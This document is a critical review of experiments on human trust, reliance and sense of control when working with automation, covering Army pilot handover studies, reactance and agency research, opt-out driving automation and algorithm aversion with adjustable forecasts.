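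*Teaming with Technology*, a review of research on adaptive automation, is more favourable to user control. It finds healthier patterns of trust when the user can see and quickly override the system's changes, and those changes respond to events or to her state. Because the finding combines these conditions, it does not show what the power to override contributes by itself.

There is little sign that choice improves calibration. In another of the process-control experiments, 40 people could choose among six levels of automation. Most seldom changed level, and they usually settled on one that did most of the work but left the decisions to them. They still became complacent when the automation was highly reliable. Having a choice did not prevent complacency, but because everyone had a choice, the experiment could not test whether complacency would have been worse without it.

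Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested calibration more directly. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an automated system that was sometimes wrong. In some conditions the system gave a fixed amount of information about its advice, either low or high. In another, participants could ask for more, which they did on 41% of missions, especially those that seemed difficult. Being able to ask did not make them better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The extra information did not improve accuracy in the fixed conditions either, so the choice may not have helped because the information was of little use in this task.

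## US Army aviators with voluntary and forced handovers

In March 2026, the US Army received an experimental Black Hawk helicopter with a highly automated flight system (Scientific Frontline, *DARPA-developed autonomous helicopter technology transitions to U.S. Army*, 2026). The Army therefore has a practical interest in how pilots and automation should hand control to each other. Its Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which studies the health and performance of aircrew, has published two experiments on the subject in its 2026 report series. Both tested experienced aviators and measured trust as well as performance, which few of the earlier comparisons did.

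The laboratory had little earlier work to build on. For *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) searched four databases and got 2,555 results, about half of them duplicates. Only 13 articles had used adaptive automation in aviation. The review recommends that pilots always be able to intervene manually.

### The simulated cockpit

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators, 23 of them men, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They had to put out warning lights within five seconds, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and keep two fuel tanks near 2,000 units. Automation could take over any of these tasks. Vogl and colleagues set it to score 85 out of 100 on the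 joystick task and 80 on the others, so that it did about as well as a novice or slightly better.

A computer model estimated workload from the combination of tasks the pilot faced at each moment. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system picked the task that would reduce workload the most if automated. When it fell below a lower limit, the system picked a task to give back to the pilot. With voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest the handover, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handovers, the system made the change and the pilot could not prevent or reverse it. That puts forced handovers at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts without giving the human a veto.

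Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. The opaque display had only the automation switches, while the transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate and its limits. The panel also let pilots change some of the automation's rules, so pilots with the transparent display had a little control even when handovers were forced.

Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations of display and handover. The simulation froze occasionally for questions that tested the pilots' situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. After each block, the pilots rated their workload, their awareness and their trust in the system. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

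### Workload and awareness

Vogl and colleagues combined the measures of each outcome and tested the effects of display and handover, as well as how much the effect of one depends on the other (their interaction). In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. η² is the size of the effect, measured as the share of variation it accounts for after stable differences between pilots are set aside.

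| Outcome | Display | Handover | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | p = 0.002, η² = 0.35 | p = 0.205, η² = 0.07 | p = 0.006, η² = 0.29 |
| Situational awareness | p = 0.005, η² = 0.29 | p < 0.001, η² = 0.58 | p = 0.012, η² = 0.24 |
| Trust | p = 0.098, η² = 0.11 | p = 0.002, η² = 0.34 | p = 0.131, η² = 0.10 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays increased workload, that voluntary handovers improved awareness and trust, and that voluntary handovers with an opaque display worked best overall. They recommend that aircrew start or confirm each handover except in emergencies, such as an imminent collision, when the system could force a takeover. The F-16 fighter already has an automatic recovery system for that situation.

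The combined tests are hard to interpret because Vogl and colleagues reduced ten workload measures to seven components but reported degrees of freedom that fit a test of a single score. They do not explain how they formed one. The individual measures are easier to follow, and some contradict the paper's conclusions.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
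|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio score (0–100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Noticing (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
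| Share of time automated | 6% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues write that transparent displays made multitasking less efficient and that opaque ones helped pilots anticipate events, but their own averages show the opposite on both points. They reversed the sign of some measures so that high values would always mean high workload, which may explain the confusion over efficiency. Pilots rated their workload about the same with both displays. The advice to use opaque displays therefore needs checking before anyone acts on it.

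The evidence on handovers is also mixed. Pilots scored about 0.20 higher on understanding when handovers were voluntary, but part of that gain may be memory of their own actions. A sample question in this category asks which tasks were automated at any point in the previous round, and pilots who had switched the automation on and off themselves would know the answer.

Pilots noticed more when handovers were forced than when they were voluntary. They also looked back at the tracking task more often, which Vogl and colleagues count as a sign of better awareness. Four individual measures of awareness differed significantly between the two kinds of handover, and two of them were better with forced handovers.

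The effect of handover type on awareness also depended on the display. Pilots anticipated events better after voluntary handovers when the display was opaque, but better after forced handovers when it was transparent. Voluntary handovers improved understanding more with the transparent display than with the opaque one.

The radio task, which Vogl and colleagues treat as a measure of workload, produced the strongest result in favour of voluntary handovers. Pilots scored 69 on average with voluntary handovers and 44 with forced ones. Automation was on for only about a tenth of the time, so it is unlikely to have produced the 25-point gain by itself. Forced handovers may have interrupted pilots as they listened to a message or entered a frequency, but the experiment did not test this.

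### Trust inferred from gaze

Pilots rated the system's performance at 4.2 out of 7 with voluntary handovers and 4.0 with forced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of how well they understood the system were almost identical. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless report that voluntary handovers increased trust. They also write that forced handovers inflated reliance, although pilots used automation for similar amounts of time, 12% with voluntary handovers and 10% with forced ones.

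Only one individual trust measure differed significantly: how much pilots looked at the fuel task while it was automated. This was 13% with voluntary handovers and 26% with forced ones (p = 0.049 after correction for the number of tests). Pilots also looked at the other three automated tasks more with forced handovers, but those differences were not significant.

Some evidence supports treating gaze as a sign of trust. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found that people with higher trust in automation devoted less attention to monitoring.

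But pilots may watch an automated task for reasons other than low trust. When handovers are forced, the system can return the fuel task at any moment, so a pilot has good reason to watch the tanks even if she fully trusts the automation. When handovers are voluntary, she can wait to hand over the tanks until they are stable and need less watching. Vogl and colleagues did not use yoked controls to match when automation came on, so their data cannot separate these explanations from a change in trust.

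The scoring may also have inflated trust scores for voluntary handovers. Vogl and colleagues counted less gaze at an automated task as more trust, but a pilot who never automates a task cannot look at it while it is automated. If they recorded her gaze as zero, she would get the highest possible trust score for a system she had refused to use. They do not explain how they handled such cases, although the tests appear to include all 24 pilots in every condition. The effect could be large, because use varied widely when handovers were voluntary. With the opaque display, pilots used automation 15% of the time on average (standard deviation 28 percentage points), which suggests that many hardly used it and a few used it a lot.

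### Starting automation with or without a prompt

Pilots always had a choice in the laboratory's other experiment, reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The 17 aviators, 16 of them men, had an average of about 2,190 flight hours. They did the same four kinds of task in four trials of about five minutes each. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

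Pilots could turn on automation for any task at any time. If their performance on a task fell below a set level, a prompt suggested automating it. Ranes and colleagues count unprompted use of automation as delegation and use after a prompt as compliance.

Before the trials, the pilots completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust). After each trial, they completed another about their trust in the automation they had just worked with (state trust). Pilots with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust, but neither predicted whether they delegated, whether they complied or how long they used automation.

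*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also found only a weak link between the two across earlier studies, so Army pilots are not unusual in this respect. Slides published by the US National Academies warn against using trust ratings as a stand-in for dependence.

However, Ranes and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. With 17 people, the correlation between trait trust and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The state trust questionnaire also covered the automation as a whole, while pilots decided task by task whether to use it. A pilot who trusted the fuel automation but not the radio automation could not express that in a single score.

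The task itself had a clearer influence on delegation. Out of 68 pilot-trials per task (one for each pilot in each trial), pilots delegated the fuel task in 59 and tracking in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the lights in 24. Whether pilots followed a prompt depended more on how busy they felt. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not.

Each additional 10 percentage points of automated time was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. More automated time was not associated with lower workload ratings, perhaps because pilots kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over.

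### Whether agency explains the longer use

Ranes and colleagues found that total automated time was more strongly related to delegation (coefficient 0.309) than to compliance (0.193). If the coefficients refer to shares of the trial, as the graphs suggest, delegation was associated with about 31 percentage points more automated time and compliance with about 19. The researchers infer that pilots who start automation on their own initiative are more likely to leave it on, and that agency is therefore critical to how people use automation.

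Pilots had the final say both when they delegated to the automation and when they followed a prompt, since they could have ignored the prompt. The two cases differed in who first proposed the automation, so this is not a comparison between having a choice and having none.

The difference between the coefficients, 0.116, is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, their standard errors of 0.041 and 0.052 give the difference a standard error of about 0.066 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.25, which includes zero. Ranes and colleagues showed that each coefficient differed from zero, but did not test whether they differed from each other.

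Even a real difference could arise without any pilot keeping automation on more persistently, because total automated time also depends on when automation starts. Suppose one pilot turns it on 30 seconds into a five-minute trial and another responds to a prompt at 65 seconds. If neither turns it off, the first has it on for 90% of the trial and the second for 78%. Starting 35 seconds earlier would therefore account for the whole difference between the coefficients.

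Automation that followed a prompt probably started late, because prompts appeared only after performance had dipped. A pilot who automated a task early may never have seen a prompt for it, since the automation could keep her score above the threshold. According to *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, which describes the simulator, the prompt flashes until performance recovers. A pilot might take the end of the flashing as a cue to resume manual control, which would further shorten automated time after prompts.

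Ranes and colleagues did not assign pilots to delegate or comply either. Pilots who like automation may start it sooner and keep it on longer, so both behaviours may reflect a preference they already had. The statistical model allowed for differences between pilots, but their choices were still not randomised.

A fairer test would have each pilot turn on the automation at set moments, sometimes on her own initiative and sometimes after a prompt. Researchers could then measure how long she waited before turning it off. To test agency itself, they would also need some handovers she could not refuse.

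### Use that did not follow reliability

Vogl and colleagues write that voluntary handovers improved calibration, but they kept the automation's reliability constant, so they could not tell whether pilots' trust or use would change with it. Less monitoring does not by itself mean better calibration, since automation that scores 80 out of 100 still needs some monitoring.

Ranes and colleagues varied the automation's reliability, and pilots used it about equally at 70% and 90%. Being free to decline the automation was evidently not enough to make them use it more when it was more reliable. All the pilots had that freedom, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been better or worse calibrated without it.

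Ranes and colleagues suggest that pilots considered both levels good enough. The pilots may also have struggled to tell them apart. In this simulator, a reliability of 70% does not mean that the automation is wrong 30% of the time. It is a target score, which the automation reaches by responding more slowly or less precisely. For the warning lights, the response time is

t = L(1 − R/100)

where L is the time limit and R is the reliability. With the five-second limit that Vogl and colleagues used, automation at 90% puts out a light after 0.5 seconds and automation at 70% after 1.5 seconds. A pilot busy with three other tasks could easily miss that difference. Vogl and colleagues later added more noticeable errors, such as static when the automation chose the wrong radio channel.

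A rough calculation suggests that the difference in reliability mattered even if pilots did not notice it. If a pilot scores m by hand and automation scores R, automating a task for another 10% of the time changes her score by 0.1(R − m). Average reliability across the trials was 80%, so the observed gain of 1.06 points implies a manual score of about 69. At that score, automating a task for another 10% of the time would add about 2.1 points when reliability is 90% and almost nothing when it is 70%. Pilots trying to maximise their scores would therefore have used the more reliable automation much more. The calculation assumes that automation caused the higher scores and that handing over one task did not improve performance on the others.

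The pilots' choice of tasks suggests that the second assumption may well be wrong. Pilots in Vogl and colleagues' experiment did nearly nine-tenths of the work by hand, so the results show roughly how well pilots do each task.

| Task | Average score in Vogl and colleagues' experiment | Share of pilot-trials with delegation in Ranes and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 57 | 37% |
| Warning lights | 66 | 35% |
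| Tracking | 79 | 75% |
| Fuel | 79 | 87% |

The two experiments used different pilots and may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a pilot who compared these scores with automation at 70% would automate the radio and lights and keep the tracking and fuel tasks. Ranes and colleagues' pilots mostly did the opposite. They may still have chosen well, because tracking and fuel need constant attention, while lights and radio calls need it only intermittently. Handing over a continuous task could therefore raise a pilot's scores on the other three tasks by more than it lowers the score on that one. To judge the pilots' choices, researchers would have to measure each pilot's score on all four tasks with and without each kind of automation.

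## Experiments on perceived autonomy and resistance to machines

Vogl and colleagues reported more trust when Army pilots could decline a handover, but their experiment could not show why. Psychology offers three possible explanations. Reactance is the resistance people feel when something threatens a freedom they thought they had. Self-determination theory treats autonomy as a basic human need. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own actions.

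These explanations lead to different predictions about trust. If people resist because of reactance, a machine they cannot refuse will annoy them, and restoring the choice will remove the annoyance without making the machine seem more dependable. If autonomy is a need that contributes to trust, people should trust a machine more when they feel free in using it. A stronger sense of agency could raise or lower trust, since someone who feels that she caused a good result may credit herself instead of the machine.

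### Advice that sounds like an order

Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, define reactance as the motivation to restore a threatened freedom, for instance by doing what is forbidden. Researchers can measure it through anger and negative thoughts, or through behaviour. In the behavioural version, reactance occurs when

P(A | N, S) < P(A | N, no S)

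where A means that the person takes an action, N that the action is necessary, and S that a system prompts it. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose an energy-saving wash without any advice, and only 50 in 100 do so after a robot tells them to. The advice has then backfired. If the inequality points the other way, people have complied. As Boos and colleagues note, a person can also decline advice without any anger, so behaviour alone does not reveal the emotion.

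In *The Dominant Robot*, Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010) had a robot give people threatening advice during a washing-machine task. The advice caused reactance, especially when the robot's goals conflicted with the person's. The same researchers then gave people online advice about saving energy with a washing machine. Some read only the text, while others also saw a still picture or a short film of a robotic agent. Reactance was higher with the picture or the film, and the results supported earlier findings that controlling language provokes it. In both experiments the machine only gave advice, so the wording could make people feel less free without taking control away from them.

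More human-like machines do not always provoke more resistance. Boos and colleagues cite research in which robots with more social cues, such as facial expressions, attracted more sympathy and less reactance. *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* cites work by Pizzi and colleagues in which people felt more reactance towards a digital assistant that was not human-like, especially if it started the interaction.

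It is less clear that reactance lowers trust. Boos and colleagues describe a study in which a robot recommended one of two charities for a donation. People who trusted and liked the robot felt less reactance, and those who trusted it complied more. This suggests that trust may come first and protect against reactance. Neither reactance nor compliance predicted whether people intended to use the robot again. Participants had no reason to prefer either charity, so they may have followed the robot because the choice did not matter to them.

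### Feeling free and reporting trust

According to self-determination theory, people are more motivated when three basic psychological needs are met: autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). The theory is about motivation, not trust, but in *Motivation to interaction media*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether these needs also predict trust in self-driving technology.

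In an online study, 155 Beijing drivers watched two short videos. One was about a windscreen alert showing how long pedestrians would take to cross, and the other was about a human-looking animated assistant. After each video, drivers rated their trust in the technology, their intention to use it and how far it met the three needs.

Drivers who felt more autonomy also reported more trust. With the other two needs held constant, drivers who scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy scored, on average, 0.35 standard deviations higher on trust in the alert and 0.60 higher on trust in the assistant. Autonomy also predicted intention to use both.

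But Xie and colleagues did not give some drivers more control than others, and nobody used either system. Three-quarters of the drivers had no experience of autonomous vehicles. The questionnaires also overlapped. The autonomy items covered whether the technology felt intrusive or controlling, and the trust items covered whether it was deceptive or made the driver wary. Someone who disliked the assistant would have scored it badly on both. A statistical check of whether the two scales measured different things gave 0.86 for the alert and 0.90 for the assistant, where 1 would mean they were indistinguishable.

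*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a different pattern in people's behaviour in an experiment on AI advice. People who felt more autonomous overrelied on the AI slightly less, but their decisions were also slightly less accurate. Both correlations were −0.15, so perceived autonomy accounted for about 2% of the variation in overreliance and in accuracy. These people may have followed the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, which would reduce overreliance without making them better at judging when to follow it. Causation could also run the other way, since accepting a lot of advice may make people feel less autonomous.

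### Measuring the sense of agency with time

People asked how much control they felt may give the answer that seems reasonable, so researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement. A shorter estimate is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

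Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at flying. Each participant watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft got in the way. The aircraft then had to change heading, with one of four divisions of labour:

1. The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out.
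2. The system chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
3. The system chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The system did everything while the participant watched.

A message then showed whether the conflict was resolved. It appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. Their estimates increased with each step towards full automation, although not clearly at the shortest delay. Their ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre fell at each step.

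In the fully automatic condition, participants timed the delay from a green light and a sound instead of a button press, so that condition is not quite comparable with the others. But the estimates also rose across the first three conditions, which all included the press. Having a part in the decision therefore seems to matter even when the final action is the same. If a system asks only for approval, the person who presses the button may feel little responsibility for the result. Berberian and colleagues did not measure trust.

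Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, cite an experiment by Zanatto and colleagues in which people's sense of agency fell when a machine limited what they could do or whether they acted, but not when it limited only the timing. Refusing is a choice about whether to act, so this result suggests that losing the ability to refuse should weaken people's sense of agency.

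Help from a machine does not always have this effect. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, drivers rated their sense of agency about the same with and without help slowing down. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, describe research by Ueda and colleagues in which assistance raised the sense of agency until automation exceeded about 90%. Above that level, it fell even though performance kept improving, perhaps because people could no longer take credit for the result.

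### When agency and acceptance diverge

Vantrepotte and colleagues also ran an experiment that casts doubt on the time measure. Participants saw a moving cloud of dots and had to press a key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key, and on others they had to press the one the system picked. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two. The analysis covered 34 people.

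When the system did not display its confidence, people underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds on forced trials and by 121 on free ones. Greater underestimation is usually interpreted as a stronger sense of agency, which would mean that people felt more agency when they had no choice. When the system displayed its confidence, there was no clear difference between free and forced trials. People also underestimated the delay more with the least reliable system than with the most reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that the measure partly reflects mental effort, and an unreliable assistant requires more of it. Bergström et al. (2022) question more generally whether objective and subjective measures of control capture the same thing.

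Participants found the least reliable system the least useful, giving it an average score of 45, compared with 67 for the most reliable one. Yet the least reliable system produced the strongest sense of agency on the time measure, so designers cannot assume that strengthening agency will make people accept a machine.

People also learned how reliable the system was when they could not refuse it. On forced trials, they rated their confidence that the system had chosen correctly on a scale from 1 to 8, and the average was 5.0 for the least reliable system, 5.4 for the middle one and 5.8 for the most reliable. They found out after every trial whether the choice had been right, and this feedback may have helped them judge reliability more than being able to refuse would have. By contrast, the pilots in Ranes and colleagues' study were free to decline automation but used it about equally at two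 levels of reliability.

Chen and Zhang studied risk-taking behaviour, not reliance on the machine. Their participants earned money by inflating a virtual balloon and lost the money from that balloon if it burst. In one experiment, 43 students had varying control over how inflation began, after which the balloon kept growing until they stopped it. When the start was more automated, they felt less control and took fewer risks. In another experiment, participants felt a stronger sense of agency when the aid was more reliable, the reverse of what Vantrepotte and colleagues found with the time measure. A weaker sense of agency may therefore make people more cautious, but being cautious in a gamble does not necessarily mean they distrust the machine.

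### A car that takes over unless the driver objects

Hock, Babel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Opt-Out Permission Policies to Maximize the Use of Automated Driving*, tested a veto in a driving simulator. Nineteen students drove in a city, on a highway and on a rural road. The car offered automated driving in nine situations, such as a traffic jam or a left turn.

For six drivers, the car took over after a ten-second countdown unless they pressed a button to stop it. This opt-out design corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. For seven others, the car stayed in manual mode after the countdown unless they had opted in. The remaining six had an activation button and no countdown. All the drivers could decline automation or switch it off at any time, so the groups differed in what happened if the driver did nothing.

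| | Plain button | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the route driven automatically | 94% | 84% | 89% |
| Felt persuasive (0–7) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Felt patronising (0–7) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Felt comfortable (0–7) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The opt-out design did not increase use of the automation compared with the other groups, and trust did not differ between groups during or after the drives. Drivers found the opt-out design more persuasive and tended to find it more patronising, though the latter difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some irritation with no change in trust is roughly what reactance theory would predict. With six or seven drivers per group, though, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect on trust. Nearly everyone used the automation whenever they could, so the default had little room to increase use.

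In the opt-out group, the countdown ran out and automation started by default in only 13% of cases. The drivers mostly pressed the button to start it sooner. Half of them liked the idea of automatic activation, and one was glad not to have to decide.

The more serious problem was confusion about who was driving. One driver heard the announcement that automation would start in ten seconds, thought it was already on, and approached the end of a traffic jam at about 100 km/h before braking hard. Another was changing lanes when the car took over and steered back. Hock and colleagues argue that such confusion is likely because the driver takes no deliberate action when control passes to the car. Being able to veto the automation therefore did not ensure that drivers knew when they needed to control the car themselves.

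### How much people will give up for control

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) asked people to weigh control against a better outcome. The paper gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples it describes add up to 631. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would prefer an algorithm or a human expert to make a decision. Either one might give the participant the final say or act automatically, and the expected outcome with either might be better or worse.

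In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. In the second, they had a real £1 to invest, and those who picked an option with control could press a button to buy or abort. In the third, they imagined using a dating service. The table shows how much of the variation in preference came from what the algorithm offered.

| Experiment | Better outcome | Effect of control | Effect of better outcome |
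|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 21% return instead of 3% | 1.4% | 25.5% |
| Real £1 investment | 21% return instead of 3% | 0.5%, not significant | 24.8% |
| Imagined dating | 95% accuracy instead of 75% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

In the imagined investment, having the final say raised the algorithm's average rating by 0.50 points, and an extra 18 percentage points of return raised it by 2.40. If ratings rise linearly with return, control was worth roughly 0.50/2.40 × 18, or just under four percentage points of return. The same calculation for the dating experiment makes control worth about 26 percentage points of accuracy, more than the full accuracy gap tested.

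The comparison between investing and dating depends on the performance gaps that Schaap and Bosse chose. A 21% return is seven times a 3% return, whereas 95% accuracy is only moderately better than 75%, so control might have seemed less important in dating if the weaker service had been worse. Only the investment experiments had a version with real money, and the stake was just £1, so it is unclear whether people would value control as highly when choosing a real partner.

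People may also have wanted control in order to get better results, a practical reason that has little to do with autonomy or resentment. Someone using a dating service knows her own taste well and can veto an obviously bad match, while an investor who has been promised 21% has little information that would help him improve on the algorithm's decision. A similar reason could explain why people like algorithms whose forecasts they can adjust slightly.

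These experiments measured preference, not trust. They show that any general dislike of algorithms was weak, since people had no significant preference for the human in either investment experiment and only a slight one in dating.

### Whether the explanations can be separated

| Research | What varied | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roubroeks and colleagues | The robot's wording and goals | Reactance |
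| Xie and colleagues | Only which technology drivers saw | Trust and intention |
| Berberian and colleagues | Actual control | Sense of agency |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | Actual control, reliability and displayed confidence | Sense of agency, confidence and acceptability |
| Hock and colleagues | The default, with a right to decline in every group | Use, trust and attitudes to the interface |
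| Schaap and Bosse | Described control in two experiments, actual control in one | Preference, close to intention |

None of these experiments can show whether choice builds trust or only prevents resentment. The reactance studies varied how free people felt, but not what they could do. The agency experiments did vary what people could do, but didn't measure trust as a general attitude. Hock and colleagues came closest by measuring both trust and irritation, but all their drivers could decline, so they had no comparison group without that choice.

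A clearer test would vary the machine's tone and the power to refuse separately, giving some people a polite system and others a bossy one, and letting half of each group refuse it. If choice only prevents resentment, it should raise trust mainly in the bossy system. If autonomy itself builds trust, choice should raise trust in the polite system too. The researchers would also need to vary how often the machine was right, to see whether choice helped people match their trust to its accuracy.

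The stakes would also matter. Participants in these experiments risked little by ignoring a robot or stopping a simulated car, but an employee who resists a system her employer requires may put her job at risk.

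## Forecasting algorithms that users may adjust

Statistical formulas often predict outcomes better than people do, including how a student will perform at university and whether a prisoner will reoffend. Many people whose work involves prediction still rely on their own judgement. In a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

The term for this reluctance, algorithm aversion, comes from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who used it more narrowly to mean avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Most of their participants were willing to rely on an algorithm before they knew how well it performed. After seeing its mistakes, many preferred human forecasts, even if they had also seen that the human's mistakes were larger. *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst's doctoral dissertation, explains that people lose confidence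 faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found another reason in seven studies of consumers, who often wrongly assumed that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes.

Nearly every forecasting algorithm makes errors that its users will notice, so people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make errors could reject almost all of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

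### A model to take, leave or adjust

In the first of the three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile scores of 20 real American high school students on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. They could also use a statistical model based on the same facts. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

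Participants earned $5 if their predictions were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles of error. They would earn $2 by using the predictions of a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making any predictions, most of them had to decide whether to use the model, under terms that varied by group.

| Group | Terms for using the model | Share who chose it |
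|---|---|---|
| Can't change | Accept all 20 forecasts as they are | 32% |
| Adjust by 10 | Move any forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Change 10 | Replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Use freely | See every forecast and use it as they like | No decision needed |

Being able to adjust the forecasts more than doubled the share of people who chose the model. Practical advantages explain part of this increase. People with an adjustable model could combine its forecasts with their own judgement, which people who turned the model down couldn't do because they didn't see its forecasts. They could also leave every forecast unchanged, so they lost nothing compared with people who had the fixed model.

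Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to accept those made by another person. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others another person's. Being able to adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised acceptance of the model's from 46% to 69%, and of the other person's from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to commit in advance to any judgement but their own. When they couldn't adjust the forecasts, participants accepted the model's more than twice as often as the other person's, which is hard to explain as a general dislike of algorithms.

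After the task, participants rated their confidence in the model and in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in this study or the next. The chance to adjust the forecasts thus changed how many people used the model without clearly changing participants' confidence in it.

### Why the size of the adjustment hardly mattered

The second study used the same task with 816 people online. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2.

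With about 208 people in each group, these figures can't rule out a modest effect of the limit's size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the 10-percentile and 2-percentile groups runs from about −6 to +12 points. Still, letting people adjust the forecast within even the smallest limit raised use by about 21 points. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast but not necessarily more of it.

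A model that people can adjust by only 2 percentiles gives them little room to correct its errors, so expecting to correct them would be a poor reason to choose it. Even if someone moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and the bonus would stay the same because it changed only at 15 and 20. Participants may still have chosen the model for that reason, since they may not have worked this out. They also chose before seeing any forecasts, so they could not know how far they would want to move them.

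Most people did not use the full adjustment they were allowed. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2. Limits below 2 remain untested, and if the limit were small enough, people would presumably stop regarding the adjustment as control.

Counting how many people chose the model overstates how much they relied on it. Dietvorst and colleagues define use as the weight a person gives to the algorithm's forecast, so someone who moves a forecast by 8 percentiles uses the algorithm less than someone who leaves it alone. By that standard, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did not clearly increase reliance. More people chose the model than in the group that couldn't change it, but they also departed from its forecasts, and their final forecasts were not, on average, significantly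 closer to the model's. With limits of 5 and 2 percentiles, the final forecasts were significantly closer.

### Satisfaction and confidence after errors

A model's mistakes seem to discourage people from using it, but participants in the first two studies chose the model before they had experienced any. The third study therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half of the 818 participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. All participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round.

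People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with their method than people who could not. They were slightly more confident that it had performed well, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who could adjust forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust them freely.

In the second round, 30% of people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use them unchanged in the first. Those who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves. This is the best evidence in these studies that being able to adjust an algorithm increases trust in it as well as use.

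Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation in a footnote. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own forecasting. People who adjusted the model learned that the forecasts they had helped to make still had large errors. This may have lowered their confidence in their own ability rather than raised their confidence in the model.

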